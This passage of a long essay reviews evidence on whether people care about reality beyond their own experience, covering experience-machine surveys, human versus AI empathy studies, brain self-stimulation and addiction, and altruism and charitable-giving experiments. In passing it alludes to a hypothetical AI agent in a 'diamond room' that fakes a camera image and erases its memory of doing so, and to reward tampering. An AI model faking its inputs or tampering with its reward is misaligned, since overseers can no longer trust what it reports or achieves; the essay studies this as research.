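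*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) develops another objection, which applies to every comparison of this kind. When two lives feel exactly alike, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that living in reality would make a life 10 points better. The real life is then worth an extra half a point on average. That is enough to settle a tie, but a single extra point of pleasure would outweigh it. We therefore can't tell from Rowland's result whether people care about reality a lot or hardly at all.

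This is a serious problem for an argument against hedonism. It is less serious for the claim about human goals, because a person who picks the real life just in case gives some weight to something besides experience. The greater difficulty is that participants with no preference could be swayed by very little. A faint sense that reality is the respectable answer would be enough, and it could lead nearly all of them to tick the same box. The explanations participants wrote are evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence.

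Weijers and Nicholls would rather have people rate two lives from 1 to 10, one very pleasant and spent entirely in a machine, the other only slightly pleasant but real. This would allow equal ratings, and preferring the real life would mean accepting less pleasure. The ratings would still measure only which life people think is better for the person living it, so someone studying goals would also need to ask respondents which life they would choose.

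### "I cannot ignore my husband and son"

The reasons people give are often more useful than the percentages, though philosophers studying well-being have treated many of these reasons as mistakes. In Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario, about a third of those who stayed in reality showed "imaginative resistance", meaning they didn't accept some part of the story. For example, they worried that the machine would break down. Another 9% thought coming out every two years would be depressing. About 10% found the machine scary or unnatural. Weijers counted this as overactive imagination, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

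Philosophers aren't much better than other people at following the thought experiment's rules. Guido Löhr gave several versions of the machine scenario to philosophers and to people without philosophical training, and the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, he found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Another said their girlfriend would be sad. In the much larger 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 77% said they would not enter the machine and about 13% said they would, but the question did not cover their reasons.

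Under Nozick's rules, the husband and son are irrelevant, because they can have machines of their own and the question is only what would be best for the person deciding. The philosopher's reply is the wrong answer to that question, but it still suggests something about the philosopher's goals. The machine could supply a perfect experience of a husband and son who are well and happy, and the philosopher would never discover that the real ones were alone. If the goal were to experience a happy family, the machine would achieve it. The philosopher refuses anyway, apparently because the goal concerns the two actual people.

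Only some reasons for refusing the simulation are evidence of a goal about the world. Fear of a breakdown isn't, because someone who wanted only pleasant experiences would have the same fear. The same is true of dreading the days outside the tank. A student in Weijers's sample who refused because of responsibilities to others was ignoring the instructions, but was also describing a goal about the world. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer similarly object that moral concerns distort comparisons between equally pleasant real and simulated lives, since only the real life can contribute something to the world. If they are right, the comparisons are weaker evidence about well-being and stronger evidence about what people care about.

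People's stated reasons for refusing the machine may be unreliable because, as Weijers notes, they may invent an explanation for a judgment whose real cause was unconscious. Someone who rejects the machine out of habit might cite family because it is an obvious and respectable reason. Others might refuse because they can't face the pain of saying goodbye, even though Nozick asked readers to disregard brief distress. Matthew Silverstein also argues that the desire for reality is itself a product of the pursuit of pleasure.

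### Does it matter who is left outside?

Weijers later suspected that relationships might explain most of what had looked like status quo bias. In his 2018 study, he asked US adults recruited online to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. Life there would be vastly more enjoyable, with no illness or disability, and would include enhanced versions of their favorite people, though none of those people would be real. Of 140 respondents, 42% thought they should accept.

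Another 101 respondents read the same story, except that all their family, friends and dependents had already moved into machines of their own, and the respondents would have no further contact with them anywhere. In this version, 68% accepted. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people.

We can't tell from the 26-point difference whether people cared about their actual family or wanted only pleasant company. The machine offers the same experiences in both stories, but staying in the real world means a lonely life in the second. People with either goal would therefore be more willing to leave in the second story.

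The respondents who refused are more informative. In the first story, 58% turned down a life that would feel far better and seem to contain everyone they loved. In the second, 32% refused even though they had nobody left to stay for. Some may have refused because of status quo bias, since all of them were choosing from within reality, and others may not have believed in the machine. Any remaining refusals would come from people who want something from reality besides the relationships they already have.

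An experimenter could separate the two kinds of goal by keeping the experience of both lives fixed and changing only what happens to the people outside. The experimenter could ask respondents whether they would enter the machine if their family would then thrive, and whether they would if their family would then suffer, given that they would never find out once inside. Someone who cares only about experience should be equally willing in both cases. Nozick and Weijers exclude this comparison by telling people to ignore the effects on others, which makes sense in a study of well-being.

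Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's choices. In the first story, people were more likely to accept if they were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week. We would expect the result for depression if people weigh pleasure against reality, because someone who gets little enjoyment from real life has more to gain from the machine. But Weijers described his analysis as fishing, and he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

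### A choice nobody has faced

Nobody in these studies could actually enter a machine. Smith argued that this makes surveys on the subject hopeless, because respondents can't take on the state of mind of someone who faces the real decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that detachment is an advantage, since calm people are likely to judge more rationally what is valuable. That reply may work in a debate about value, but it doesn't help much in determining what people's choices aim at, because a person can calmly judge that reality is better and still enter the machine when given the chance.

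The answers may also depend on when people are asked. Weijers told Mousa that as people get used to virtual technology, they will care less and less whether something is virtual. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* cites Nozick's suggestion in 2000 that virtual pleasures might become so great that many people would spend most of their days and nights on them, while the rest would find this deeply disturbing. We can't tell from the surveys whether attitudes have already changed, because Weijers's 16% in 2012 and 42% in 2018 came from different populations, and the machine in the later survey also abolished illness.

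De Brigard cites the behavior of people who use *Second Life*, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfillment. These users have not given up on reality in Nozick's sense, because they can leave whenever they like and the characters they meet are often controlled by other people. Two people can have as real a friendship through animated figures as they can by letter.

Chatbots come closer to the experience machine. Mousa quotes a user whose AI companion had been "crying since the morning" over things it could not mention. The user had promised to help it through. There may be nobody to help, but the user still seems to care what is real, because the promise makes most sense if the user believes that someone is suffering and wants the suffering to stop.

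## Do people want the real thing when a substitute feels the same?

The experience machine is hypothetical, but people often choose between something real and a substitute that feels much the same. They can buy a good print instead of a painting, or get sympathy from a chatbot instead of a person. Someone who cares only about experience should take whichever is cheaper or more pleasant. Researchers have studied such choices using children's blankets, artworks and messages of sympathy. The main evidence against a preference for the real thing comes from drugs and brain stimulation, which act directly on the reward system. Some people and animals pursue them at the expense of almost everything else.

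### A machine that copies blankets

Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. The machine was really a conjurer's cabinet, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than a copy of a favorite toy. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object.

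People may prefer originals because of their status or resale value, or because they suspect that copies have flaws. The blanket study makes the first two explanations unlikely, since an old blanket has no status or resale value. It also counts against the third, because children who simply distrusted the machine should have been just as reluctant to take a copy of a toy. But a child may accept a small flaw in a toy and not in the blanket they need to fall asleep. The second study controls better for distrust of copies and for price, because the children didn't insist on the original of every valuable object. It can't rule out status, since a child might enjoy telling friends that they own something of the Queen's.

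Children seem to think that some copies are incomplete. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom appeared to duplicate a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. Scientific American reported that most of the children believed both hamsters had physical traits such as a broken tooth, but about half doubted that they shared memories. When the experimenters introduced the first hamster by name, as Dax, about 70% doubted that its mental traits had been copied.

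A child might therefore refuse a copied teddy bear because it wouldn't remember them. The child would believe the copy was flawed, but in a way that nobody could see or feel. Wanting the original for this reason is still a goal about the world, even though the bear has no memories. It resembles Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

For adults, the usual example is art. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments with imaginary cases in which someone duplicated an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and varied how the original and the duplicate came to exist. According to the British Psychological Society, the results suggest that people value an original artwork partly as a unique creative performance and partly because it came from the artist's own hand. *The Mind in the Object* reports conflicting studies, in which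 none of physical touch, creative performance, scarcity or uniqueness explained why people value symbolic objects. It proposes that people value the human expression in these objects. Under all of these explanations, people value a fact about an object's history that they may not be able to see in the object itself.

Art is still weaker evidence than the blankets. Original paintings sell for more than copies, so someone who rates an original as more valuable may just be estimating its price. A better test would offer a choice between a genuine painting that everyone else will always think is a copy and a copy that everyone else will always think is genuine. Someone who wants money or admiration should choose the copy.

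### Sympathy from a chatbot

Unlike a painting or a blanket, a person who writes a kind message might care about the recipient. Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters to recipients in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants wrote about an emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that another person had written theirs. Participants found the replies less empathic when they believed an AI had written them.

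The label made almost no difference when the AI's reply focused on showing that it understood the participant's feelings. But participants rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher when they thought the replies came from a person. This makes sense if they were judging whether the message was true. A program can describe someone's situation correctly without feeling anything, but a message that claims to share their sadness is false if its author has no feelings.

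Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the experiments with a newer AI model and 272 people. The label had a somewhat larger effect than in the original, 0.47 standard deviations instead of 0.34. Both effects are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.34 means that a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

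An AI wrote the replies in both groups, so better human writing can't explain the difference. But the label changed how the replies felt, so in one sense the substitute did not feel the same as the real thing. Someone who wanted only to feel cared for would also do better with the human label, and a false one, like the one used here, would work just as well. Researchers could test whether people want someone to actually care by asking them in advance whether they would prefer an honest label or a comforting false one.

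### Waiting for a human

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that people were willing to wait days or weeks. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI were mostly curious about it or wanted a quick answer.

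These reasons mix goals about one's own experience, such as feeling less lonely, with goals about another person's mind, such as having someone care. The most interesting participants chose to wait just so a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. They can't have been hoping for a more comforting message, but they may have expected comfort from knowing that someone had read their words.

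People who wait for a human reply may do so because they expect it to be better. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants learn from experience how good the replies were. In the first two of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck labeled "HUMAN" or one labeled "AI", then received and rated a reply that actually came from that source. The third study used 16 situations, some of them happy, and human replies that the researchers had selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six experiences of their own and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each.

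| Study | Participants | Human reply chosen | How much higher people rated AI replies (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57% | 0.9 |
| 2. Imagined situations, students | 196 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 3. Selected human replies, students | 195 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58% | 0.3 |

In every study, people chose human replies more often but rated AI replies higher, including on how comforted and cared for they felt. Over 20 rounds, they had a good chance to notice which deck made them feel better, so someone who wanted only comfort should have moved to the AI deck.

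The preference for humans was weak, though. In the second study, 69% of the students chose the human deck more than ten times out of 20, and 16% chose the AI deck more than ten times. We would expect roughly these figures if every student had picked the human deck with a probability of 0.58 each time, so there doesn't seem to have been a large group who always insisted on a human. Neither choice cost money or took longer, so we can't tell from these studies how much people would give up for a human reply. Some of the preference may come from a general distrust of AI. Wenger and colleagues point out that people also avoid AI advice about relationships and moral dilemmas.

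The human replies were also a poor example of the real thing. In the first two studies, research assistants wrote them before the participants arrived, for an imaginary person in the same situation. In the fourth, strangers recruited online wrote them after being told to be warm and caring. Such replies may involve little real concern for the reader, so someone who badly wants a friend to care might reasonably have almost no preference between one of them and a chatbot's.

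People may prefer AI replies when judging messages written to someone else. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI and human replies to other people's experiences. They preferred the AI's replies, even when they knew who had written each one and even when the human writers were crisis responders. These judges didn't need sympathy, so they could concentrate on the quality of the writing. People who receive such messages may still want a human to care about them.

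### AI companions

The review *AI-Generated Empathy* notes that growing numbers of people turn to AI for emotional support, although experiments still find that people prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it. Zhao and coworkers surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters. Some users said their AI companions gave them emotional support and made them less lonely, but interacting with the companions was associated with lower well-being. Zhao and coworkers stress that these are only correlations. Companions may displace relationships with people, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek out companions.

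The popularity of AI companions shows that people can value a reply that didn't come from a person. Those users may still care about the difference, since some of them have nobody to call at three in the morning. People who choose the AI when they could talk to a human are better evidence. In the fourth of Wenger's studies, 26% of participants chose the AI for most of their experiences, though the human alternative was a stranger. Researchers would learn more by offering regular users a conversation with a friend who was available at the same hour and just as patient.

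### Electrodes in the brain

Wireheading gets its name from experiments that began by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second pulses of current through an electrode in a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse. He and Peter Milner published the discovery in 1954. Olds later described rats that could stimulate themselves by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, they soon pressed it about five times an hour or less, but when it delivered current, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will choose such stimulation over food and water.

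The rats show how strongly a signal inside the brain can control behavior once an animal can produce the signal directly. We can't learn from them whether an animal with goals about the world would abandon those goals, because we don't know whether rats have any. The few human cases are more relevant but difficult to interpret.

In 1963, Robert Heath's group at Tulane University published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. He had a lever and a button that turned on the current. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) point out in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* that the published account includes no statement that he consented to the experiment or understood its purpose. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of what a person would choose freely.

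*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a later, more revealing case, in which doctors implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the report at length.

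This is close to a literal case of reward tampering, in a person with a family and a life outside the device. But it is one patient with a serious illness, and doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic case than an uneventful one. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes milder effects, based on interviews with 18 patients. Seven were in unusually high spirits for about two days after a change to their device's settings. Most enjoyed this and wished it had lasted longer, though two also found it a bit too much.

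### Wanting and liking

An animal might keep pressing a pedal to stimulate itself for some reason other than pleasure. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes how this possibility led two researchers to doubt that the animal enjoys the stimulation. The theory of addiction that Robinson and Berridge (2024) discuss in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* depends on the same distinction, between "wanting", a pull toward a reward or toward cues that predict it, and liking, the pleasure of getting it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it is not the same as consciously deciding that something is worth having.

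Their early evidence came from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two reward-related parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution reached their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without increasing their signs of enjoyment. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate the taste of chocolate and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even if they have become apathetic about getting them.

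According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of some people more sensitive to the drug and its cues. Their "wanting" grows while their liking stays the same or declines, and the change can last for years after they stop. Cues and circumstances determine when the urge appears. Flight attendants who smoke usually feel no craving during a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Some drug users pick up pebbles that look like pieces of the drug.

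In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In *Wanting what hurts*, stimulating certain neurons in the amygdala attracted rats to something that caused them pain.

The cocaine users preferred one of two buttons that produced the same experience, without knowing they had a preference. An agent whose goal was the experience itself should have had no preference. These results therefore weaken the case, made by readers of Turner's essay, that addiction is a sign people would stimulate their own reward systems if they could do so reliably. The users' behavior fits better with the learned weights in the dog example, where a feature can gain value whether or not the agent has any further reason to pursue it.

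Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, contrasts "wanting" with cognitive desire, the ordinary kind that people can consider and explain. The two usually work together. For example, a hungry person decides to have lunch, and the smell of a bakery adds urgency. But in addiction, someone can have a strong urge to take a drug while sincerely wishing to quit.

Not all drug use fits this account. Many people take drugs because they enjoy them, and many keep taking them to avoid the misery of withdrawal. Both are goals about experience. An older theory treats avoiding withdrawal as the main cause of addiction. Robinson and Berridge accept that both motives are common but argue that withdrawal can't be the main cause, because people often relapse months or years after it has ended.

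Most people who take addictive drugs don't become addicted. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, while fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties without treatment. So acting directly on the reward system is not enough by itself to replace a person's other goals.

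### Do people endorse the pull?

The woman with the electrode begged for someone to take her stimulator away even though its signal controlled most of her behavior, so some motive that opposed the stimulation must have survived. In the last version of the dog example, by contrast, repeated tampering reduced the value of the dog to zero, and an agent with those weights would have no reason to ask for help.

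We can't tell from the report what that motive was. She may have missed caring for her family, which would be a goal about the world, or she may have wanted only to stop the frequent attacks of anxiety that compulsive use had brought. The same uncertainty applies to people who want to quit drugs. A father may want to quit so that he can look after his children, which is a goal about them, or because the drug has become unpleasant, in which case he may be thinking only of how it feels.

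She asked for help but also demanded the stimulator back, and experiments can't establish which of two conflicting desires should count as someone's own. Berridge's distinction gives some support to treating the demand as addiction and the request for help as what she really wanted, because an urge can grow without any change in what a person thinks worthwhile. Other people welcome the signal without any obvious conflict, such as the patients who wished their high spirits had lasted longer.

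Human motives are mixed even within one person. The participants who kept choosing human sympathy also chose the AI about two times in five, and people who care about others sometimes avoid learning unwelcome facts about them. The argument about AI requires only that some goals be about the world, and the children who refused a copy of their blanket are stronger evidence that such goals exist than addiction is that they don't. But addiction does show that people can have such a goal and not act on it, as when someone who still loves their family spends the whole day adjusting the dial on a stimulator.

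## Do people care about the welfare of others they will never observe?

In most of the choices described so far, the person choosing also experienced the result. The children kept their blankets, and the people who chose a human reply usually got to read it. Someone who helps another person may want that person to do well, or may only want to see that person do well. Researchers can separate these goals by studying people who help someone when they will never learn the outcome.

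Suppose that helping a stranger takes an hour, which Carla and David each value at 3 points. Carla would get 5 points of pleasure from seeing the stranger's relief. David values the relief itself at 5 points, whether or not he sees it. If they will see the relief, both should help, since 5 is more than 3. If they won't, only David should.

This test removes only what Carla would have perceived later. She might still enjoy the act of helping, or enjoy imagining the stranger's relief. The test therefore can't refute the general claim that all motives are selfish. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson have tried to answer that claim with evolutionary arguments.

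### Elaine and the electric shocks

Daniel Batson and his coworkers did much of the psychological research on this subject. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) uses "empathic concern" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness toward someone in need. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that these feelings produce a desire for the other person's welfare as an end in itself.

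An early experiment tested whether people help only to stop seeing someone suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, struggling to bear electric shocks. The experimenter then asked whether they would take her place. If they refused, some students would have to watch eight more rounds, while others could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers gave the students a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look very similar to their own or very different.

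| Agreed to take the shocks | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most students with low empathy left when they could. Nearly all of those with high empathy offered to help, although they too could have stopped watching Elaine by leaving. Each percentage is based on only 11 students, but several later experiments found the same pattern. However, when Batson's team described the shocks as clearly painful, even students with high empathy helped less if they were free to leave.

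A sympathetic student who left the room would still remember Elaine, so they might help her to avoid worrying about her all evening. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget the person easily.

### Helping without news

These experiments left open the possibility that people help in order to share the other person's relief. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed this explanation in 1989, and it became known as the empathic-joy hypothesis. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) describes an experiment in which Smith and coworkers tried to produce high empathy in some participants and low empathy in others. The researchers told only some participants in each group that they would learn whether their help had worked. If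 people help in order to share the other person's joy, empathy should increase helping only among those who expect to learn the outcome.

Empathy increased helping whether or not participants expected news, as Batson's hypothesis predicts. But a check suggested that the experimental conditions had not worked as intended, so Smith and coworkers set this comparison aside and regrouped the participants by how much more empathy than distress each reported. In the new groups, empathy made no difference to helping when participants expected no news, as the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts.

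Batson and Shaw doubt that subtracting one self-report from the other gave a valid measure in this experiment. They also have little confidence in the original comparison and concluded that the hypothesis needed more testing. The regrouping also gave up the main advantage of an experiment, because people who report more empathy than distress may differ from other people in many ways.

Batson and colleagues then reported three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, participants who felt either low or high empathy for a young woman in need could help her. Some expected to hear about her improvement if they helped, and others did not.

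In the other two experiments, participants couldn't help the person in need. They chose between hearing a second interview with that person and hearing an interview with someone else. Before choosing, they read what they took to be an expert estimate that the person's situation had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving substantially by then. If the empathic-joy hypothesis is right, participants with high empathy want to share in good news, so they should choose the second interview more often as the chance of improvement rises.

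All three experiments fit Batson's hypothesis better. In the two update experiments, participants with high empathy were more likely to want to hear from the person again, but their interest did not rise steadily with the chance of good news. There was weak evidence of such a rise among participants with low empathy. The people who seek out good news may therefore be those who feel little empathy for the person involved.

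The first experiment is the most useful for judging whether people have goals about the world, because someone who helps while expecting no news can't be doing it out of curiosity or to end the suspense. Participants who asked for an update at 20% may have had one of those motives, though they were evidently not just looking for joy. Choosing an update is choosing an experience, which a goal about the world doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to do. For example, an agent in the diamond room that wants a real diamond, but can no longer do anything about it, has no use for another camera image.

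Another of Batson's experiments tested whether people want the credit for helping. Participants expected to do a task that would spare someone electric shocks, but some then learned that they wouldn't do it. Among these, participants with high empathy felt better if they learned that the person would escape the shocks anyway, much like those who did the task themselves. They seem to have wanted the person to be safe more than they wanted to be the rescuer. But they all found out what happened, so we can't tell from this result whether they wanted the person to be safe or wanted to hear that the person was safe.

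The Center for Healthy Minds' *Feeling the Happiness* (2015) reports that sharing other people's happiness predicted helpful behavior, but sharing their pain did not. This could mean that people help in order to share others' joy, or that people who care about others both help them and are pleased when things go well for them.

### Does it matter whether the help is selfless?

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues criticize Batson's strategy of ruling out selfish motives one at a time in different situations. An experiment that rules out guilt might still leave sadness as a motive, and vice versa. They propose that people help those in whom they see part of themselves.

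Researchers asked 90 students to imagine that someone had just been evicted. Depending on the group, this person was a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. The students said how much help they would give and rated their empathy and their sense of "oneness" with the person. Once the researchers took oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted helping. Batson later pointed out problems with their methods, and when his team ran two experiments that avoided those problems, empathy again predicted helping.

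Much of this dispute doesn't affect the argument about sensory reward, because a goal can be selfish and still be about the world. Suppose a man takes in his evicted brother because he regards his brother as part of himself. Cialdini and colleagues would not call this selfless, but the man still wants his brother to have somewhere to sleep, which is a fact about the world. Similarly, someone who wants to be famous after death has a selfish goal about the world.

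The experiments were mostly small, so it matters whether they replicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a preregistered 2018 study by McAuliffe and colleagues, with 680 online participants, that clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. But the empathic-joy hypothesis also predicts that empathic people will help when they expect news, so it would be more valuable to replicate the comparison between helpers who expect news and helpers who don't.

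In *Unto Others* (2000), Batson replied to Sober and Wilson's doubts about the experiments by arguing that research had already excluded the selfish explanations they offered. The encyclopedia is more cautious, because many people believe in a God who sees and rewards what they do. For participants who believe this, a sealed envelope does not keep a decision secret, and they may expect to be thanked after they die.

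### A gift that changes nothing

Economists have studied the same question by varying what a gift achieves instead of what the giver learns. They distinguish pure altruism, which is concern for the outcome, from warm glow, which is satisfaction from the act of giving itself.

In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman designed an experiment in which participants' gifts could not increase the amount a charity received. Each participant chose a charity from a list of ten, and the experimenter promised it $10. The participant then received $10 and could give any of it to the same charity, but the experimenter's contribution would fall by the same amount. If the participant gave $2, the charity got $2 from the participant and $8 from the experimenter. In one session, the experimenter promised the charity $15 and gave the participant $15.

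In Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, gifts did not change how much the charity received, so someone who cared only about that amount should have given nothing. Yet 57% of the 102 participants who understood the rules gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the money they had received. In comparable experiments where gifts did help the charity, people gave roughly 30 to 50%, so warm glow, the pleasure of giving itself, could account for a large part of ordinary giving.

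The figure may be too high, though. Confusion could only raise it, because the only possible mistake was to give when there was no reason to. In the first two sessions, 77% of the participants who understood the rules gave something, but this fell to 51% in later sessions, after the researchers added a short quiz showing that gifts made no difference. Crumpler and Grossman also note that gifts saved the experimenter money and that participants may have thought the experimenter wanted them to give. A student who gives to save the experimenter money has a goal about the world, but it has nothing to do with the charity.

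### Books for a child after a fire

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) measured both motives in one experiment. Each of 85 students was paired with a different child whose home had suffered serious fire damage. A foundation gave a fixed amount to buy the child books, and the student could add to it. Nobody else was buying the child any books. The Red Cross delivered the books, so the student never saw the child receive them.

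They measured crowd-out, the amount by which people reduce their own gifts when others give more. Suppose Nadia cares only about the child's books and her own spending, and always wants 60% of her and the foundation's combined money to go to books. Omar cares only about the act of giving, and always gives half of his own money. The table uses three of the experiment's actual budgets.

| Foundation gives | Student has | Nadia gives | Omar gives |
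|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $46 | $26 | $23 |
| $10 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| $4 | $40 | $22.40 | $20 |

Between the first two rows, $6 moves from the student to the foundation. Nadia cuts her gift by the full $6 (complete crowd-out), because she wants the child to still get $30 worth of books and doesn't mind who pays. Omar cuts his gift by $3, but only because he has less money. The last two rows show the difference more clearly, since the student has $40 in both. When the foundation gives $6 more, Nadia cuts her gift by $2.40 and Omar doesn't change his.

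When the foundation gave little, crowd-out among the real students was 97%, very close to Nadia's behavior. When it gave $28 or more, crowd-out was 82%. The theory predicts this decline for people who have both motives. As the child gets more books, another book does less good, so concern for the child becomes a weaker reason to give, while warm glow remains. The evidence for the decline is fairly weak, because one this large would occur by chance 7% of the time. But students also gave less when the foundation gave more and their own money stayed the same, and the results clearly ruled out the view that all of them were like Omar.

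To compare the strength of the two motives, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used the utility function

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g,

where x is the money the student keeps, G is the total spent on books and g is the student's own gift. The logarithms make each additional dollar count for less than the one before. The weight α measures concern for the outcome and β measures warm glow. For the students as a group, the best estimates were 0.594 for α and 0.021 for β, so warm glow made up about 3% of the weight on generosity. In separate estimates for each student, 37 cared only about the outcome, 33 had both motives and 8 had only warm glow.

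These results are compatible with Crumpler and Grossman's. People can get some satisfaction from a gift that changes nothing and still care much more about how many books a child gets when they can affect the number. The balance between these motives probably also depends on the cause. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect their estimates to apply better to other humanitarian charities than to gifts to a donor's old university.

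However, "concern for the outcome" in this model could mean wanting the child to have books or enjoying the belief that the child has them. Students with either goal should give the same amounts, as long as they trust the Red Cross. A better test of which goal people have would give them control over what they believe.

### Choosing not to know

In the basic version of a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, each participant chose between option A, which paid the participant $6 and another person $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Of 19 participants, 14 (74%) chose B.

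In another version, A still paid the participant $6 and B still paid $5, but a coin flip had determined whether the other person would get $1 from A and $5 from B, or the reverse. The participant could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Of 32 participants, 14 (44%) didn't click. Among the 16 for whom the payments were the same as in the basic version, only 6 (38%) chose B.

Someone who chose B in the basic version gave up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more. That person should also want to click. Taking A without looking pays the participant $6 and the other person an average of $3. Clicking and then choosing whichever option gives the other person $5 pays the participant an average of $5.50. Looking therefore costs the participant 50 cents on average and gains the other person $2, the same rate as before. Yet many people chose not to look, though they would probably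 have given up money at that rate if they had known the payoffs.

Vu and colleagues combined studies of this kind in a 2023 meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when the experimenter supplied it.

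This is the best evidence in this area that some apparent concern for others is about experience. A person who is generous only when forced to see the consequences may want to avoid guilt or keep a good opinion of themselves, and staying ignorant helps with both. Avoiding the information resembles plan D in the diamond room, where the agent erases its memory of faking the image. But some participants may have skipped the information because they weren't interested or didn't think about it. Most did look, even though acting on what they learned could cost them money. Curiosity could explain why they looked, but it doesn't explain why many of them then gave up a dollar.

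### After death and far away

People who leave money when they die are even less able than participants in any experiment to find out later how the recipients fare. People still write wills, and in 2007 Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that about three quarters of older single people in the United States save partly to leave something behind. But some inheritances are accidental, because people who save for a long old age may die early with money left over. In 1985 Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers argued that parents also use the prospect of an inheritance to get attention from their children. In families with more than one child, they found that the children called and visited more when the parents had more to leave.

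Life insurance avoids some of these problems. A young mother who buys a policy that pays only if she dies within 20 years can't be saving for her own old age, and her children are too young for her to be using the money to win their attention. She will never see the money spent. She gets peace of mind while she is alive, but a worthless policy would give her that too if she trusted it. If she checks whether the insurer will pay, the most natural explanation is that she wants her children to have the money.

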